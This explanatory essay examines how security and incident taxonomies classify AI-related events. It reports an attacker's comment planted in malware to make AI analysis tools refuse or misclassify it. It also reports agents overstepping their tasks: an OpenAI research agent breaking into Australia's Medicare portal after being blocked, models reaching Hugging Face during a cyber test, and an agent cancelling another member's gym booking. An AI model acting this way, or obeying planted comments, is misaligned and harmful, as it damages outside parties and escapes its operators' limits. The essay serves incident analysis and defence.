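| ATT&CK version 19, in use when ESET reported the script | No technique for prompt injection | Visual Basic, and Ingress Tool Transfer |
| ATT&CK version 20 | Indirect Prompt Injection | The same |
| Adversarial and offensive AI | Adversarial AI | Neither, unless the group used AI to write the script |

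Every scheme that covers the comment classifies it as an attack on an AI system, and none classifies the download that way. The schemes also support recording the two separately, because they may have different victims. The download harms the organisation in Ukraine, while the comment harms whoever runs the AI tool, which could be a security company in another country.

The schemes agree less about the attacker's goal. NIST's taxonomy classifies the attack under availability if the attacker meant to stop the analysis, and under integrity if the attacker meant to get the malware labelled as harmless. A single comment could do either. When attackers put similar text into Python packages in June 2026, the security company Socket listed both refusal and "premature classification" among the possible effects.

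Which of these happens depends partly on the defender. Suppose a company's tool checks 1,000 files a day, and the model refuses to analyse five malicious files because of such comments. If the tool records a refusal as "nothing found", all five get through. If it sends refusals to a person, the company has five extra files to review and may catch them all. An analyst who infers the attacker's goal from the result will therefore classify the same attack in two ways.

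ATT&CK puts prompt injection under the Execution tactic, which suits an agent that obeys a planted instruction, but this comment is meant to keep the script from being recognised. A security team that searches version 20 for ways to avoid detection could miss the technique. The Evade AI Model entry in ATLAS describes the comment's purpose better.

ESET described what the comment was for, but that doesn't show that it worked. Socket said the June version could affect tools that give a model the beginning of a file without clearly marking it as untrusted, so a better-designed tool might ignore the comment.

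Even so, real attackers have now used indirect prompt injection against AI security tools, which undermines the "demonstrated" rating that ATLAS still gave the technique in July. The two cases became public in the months before MITRE added prompt injection to ATT&CK in October. They may have contributed to that decision, but the timing is the only evidence for it.

### "Uninstructed" actions

UAC-0099 clearly attacked someone. In other cases, an agent does something that would look like an attack if a person had done it, but nobody told the agent to do it.

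In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "SI control incident" (SI means AI) for such cases. It applies when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed. Those measures must be meant to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight, but they can be implicit. The incident can happen while a developer is building or testing an agent or while a customer is using it, and it doesn't have to affect anybody outside the organisation.

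"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. The word applies to the action, not the whole task, since every agent has been given some task. The agencies count actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, because an attacker caused them.

Take the agent that finds a manager's password in a shared folder and uses it to open payroll records. Its log might look the same in all four of these situations:

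| Why the agent used the password | Did someone direct it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The company told it to | Yes, the operator | Not a control incident |
| An attacker's email contained a hidden instruction | Yes, an adversarial source | Prompt injection |
| It was clearing a backlog and the password gave it access | No | SI control incident, if the action is significant |
| A clerk asked it to, in good faith but against company rules | Yes, but perhaps neither an operator nor an adversary | Unclear |

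The last row shows a gap in the definition's wording. The clerk isn't an attacker, and the company may not regard her as the operator. If it doesn't, a literal reading of the definition would class the action as uninstructed, even though a person asked for it. A company could reasonably treat its own clerk as acting for the operator, but that is harder to argue for a member of the public using its chatbot.

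NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a "cybersecurity incident", in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for instance if an agent breaks into another company's server without authorisation. A control incident may also not involve computer security at all, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine it was supposed to leave alone.

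US law and NIST's guidance on incident response define a cybersecurity incident without mentioning an attacker. An event qualifies if it endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or violates the law or a security policy. Incident response therefore covers harm without an adversary, at least formally, while catalogues of attacks require one.

### The Medicare portal breach

The best-documented test of the new definition is an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team used an internal model on June 18 to do internet research on public spending on medicine. The agent ran into repeated blocks, looked for other ways to get the information and gained unauthorised access to the Medicare statistics portal.

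Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds details from documents released in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Without an account or password, it then made the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

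OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept its access. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the portal held aggregated statistics.

Classification depends heavily on the agent's exact instructions, but these accounts give only the subject of its task. They don't quote the prompt or mention any limits on which sites or methods the agent could use. Information Age adds that this internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

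Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone told the agent to break in. Coker, citing the BBC, reported that OpenAI said it learned of the breach in August while reviewing "misaligned model activity". That phrase also implies that nobody ordered the breach, but it comes from the company whose responsibility is in question.

On this evidence, the action was uninstructed, and probably also significant because it involved unauthorised access to a government server. The condition about the operator's controls is harder to apply, because the blocks that the agent got around protected Australian websites, while the definition concerns limits set by the operator, OpenAI. The breach qualifies because those limits can be implicit, and a request to research medical spending implicitly excludes breaking into servers. Without the word "implicit", the answer would depend on whether OpenAI had a written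 rule against it.

The failed attempt on the health institute is harder to classify. NIST, NSA and CISA also define a "near-miss", an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The attempt could be a near-miss because the agent didn't get the data. But a control incident doesn't require harm to an outsider, so trying to get past the institute's protections might already have been one.

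The older schemes give these results:

| Scheme | Result for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident | Fits, because the agent accessed non-public files without authorisation |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | No class, because nobody attacked an AI system |
| ATLAS | No suitable technique, for the same reason |
| ATT&CK | Exploit Public-Facing Application, and File and Directory Discovery, but no adversary |
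| CWE | Probably a form of injection, since the server carried out outside instructions |
| Adversarial and offensive AI | Neither, because nobody attacked AI or deliberately used it to violate security |
| Target, tool or actor | Actor |

CWE fits this case best, because a flaw in the portal is the same flaw whoever finds it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, reported a "security vulnerability". ATT&CK also describes the agent's steps well, and a rule for detecting this kind of break-in would be just as useful against a spy. An analyst would have trouble only with ATT&CK's tactics, which assume an adversary.

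### Instructions that come close to the harm

The Medicare breach is fairly easy to call uninstructed because researching medical spending is so different from hacking. The label is harder to apply when the assigned task is closer to the harm that results.

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described OpenAI models that had accessed Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI had given the models a benchmark test to measure their maximum cyber capability (ASD, 2026). Because the test called for hacking, an analyst can't classify the access as uninstructed just because it involved hacking. The classification depends on whether Hugging Face was within the scope of the test. If OpenAI had allowed the models to attack only practice machines, breaking into an outside platform would be a control incident,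 even though the same technique was permitted on those machines.

A customer can cause a similar problem with an everyday request. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes a man who asked the OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent found that the booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled another member's place.

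The man had asked for the result but not the method. His request also had an obvious innocent meaning: watch for a free place and book it quickly. Cancelling someone else's reservation was therefore probably uninstructed, but it might not be "significant" enough to count, since one person lost one gym class. The definition has no threshold, although the agencies say severity depends on the actions and their impact.

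The gym case also shows how a dishonest user could exploit the category. Someone who wants another member's place could make the same request, knowing what the agent is likely to do, and then blame the agent. If earlier messages show that the user had seen the agent cancel other people's bookings and then repeated the request, "uninstructed" would be a poor description. An analyst needs the whole conversation, and perhaps evidence from outside it, to tell whether the user expected the agent to act this way.

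### Whether ATLAS still leaves out misuse and unsafe behaviour

One response to these cases is to widen the security catalogues. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, criticised ATLAS for concentrating on attacks such as those that cause misclassification and omitting "unsafe behavior or misuse scenarios". The closest entry at the time was a broad technique, System Misuse for External Effect, which they thought was too general for a developer who wanted to know how people might use a model for disinformation, hacking or biological weapons.

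One proposal would list attackers' methods in two catalogues. The "effect on model" catalogue would cover manipulating a model, for instance by getting past its safety rules, and the "effect on world" catalogue would cover using a model to harm other people or systems. An intrusion aided by a jailbreak could appear in both, much as it can count as both adversarial and offensive AI.

The criticism about misuse is now only partly right. Both ATLAS and ATT&CK have some entries for attackers who use AI, and the July 2026 release of ATLAS lists several kinds of external harm. But neither catalogue sets out, step by step, how someone would use a model in a biological attack, and there is good reason not to publish that. Ee and colleagues wanted the owners of such a catalogue to consider limiting public access.

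The criticism about unsafe behaviour still holds. ATLAS covers an attacker who hijacks an agent's tools, but it has no technique for an agent that goes beyond its task without an attacker. MITRE has added many entries on agents since 2023, but the tactics in ATLAS still describe what an adversary is trying to do, so the Medicare breach remains outside the catalogue.

### The argument over needing an adversary

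Ee and colleagues argue that catalogues of attacks work poorly for harms that no specific malicious actor causes, such as misinformation and mass unemployment. They recommend that developers combine these catalogues with other ways of managing risk.

They also suggest that a catalogue could treat some autonomous agents as a kind of malicious actor, because a capable system pursuing a goal might search for gaps in a defence much as a person would. The Medicare agent did something like this when it was blocked and tried another route. Treating the agent as an intruder leads the portal's owner to sensible decisions, such as fixing the flaw and checking which files the agent touched.

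"Malicious" is still a bad description of an agent looking for spending statistics. It could lead investigators to search for a hostile group, its servers and its next target, which may not exist. The remedy also differs, because OpenAI can change a model or restrict its internet access, but no one has that control over UAC-0099. Such a change could prevent similar breaches of many websites at once.

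This difference supports the view that security taxonomies should cover only attacks and leave accidents to incident and safety schemes. In line with this view, NIST excludes failures without adversarial use from its taxonomy and defines control incidents elsewhere. Counting control incidents as attacks in statistics could also mislead managers into thinking that criminals had become more active.

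But separate schemes only work if people use the right one, and Australia's response suggests that they may not. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's processes suited malicious activity but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

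Classification explains only a small part of the delay, though. The agent broke in on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, but did not email Services Australia until September 10, 83 days after it happened. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. A perfect category would have saved at most those nine days, some of which were spent confirming that the flaw was real.

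Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that AI incidents don't match any hazard in the government's crisis framework and should have their own category. The Medicare breach is weak support for this because it fits the nearest existing category, "cyber incident". The framework defines that as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data, and the agent breached confidentiality by reading non-public files. An unauthorised payment by an agent would be a better example, since it might not involve breaching a computer system.

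A separate category could still be useful if it came with different duties. A developer may be the only party that knows what its agent was told to do, so officials need a way to get that information quickly. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents. The government accepted all of the review's 18 recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), but accepting them did not create a duty to report.

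The dispute is easier to settle for the steps of an incident than for the incident as a whole. Services Australia could use ATT&CK to record how the agent got in and what it read, because those facts don't depend on who was responsible. An incident scheme could record that the agent acted without instructions and that OpenAI operated it. This would avoid the need to add an "AI accident" technique to ATT&CK or to attribute the incident to an adversary that didn't exist.

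An analyst must also be able to leave the cause open. If Services Australia had noticed the break-in on June 19, its staff would have seen strange requests to a server and a new test file. They could not have known whether the requests came from a spy, a criminal's agent or a research model that had exceeded its task. They therefore could not have applied a rule that only attacks belong in the catalogue, and the sensible first entry would have recorded the technique and marked the cause "unknown" until OpenAI supplied its records.
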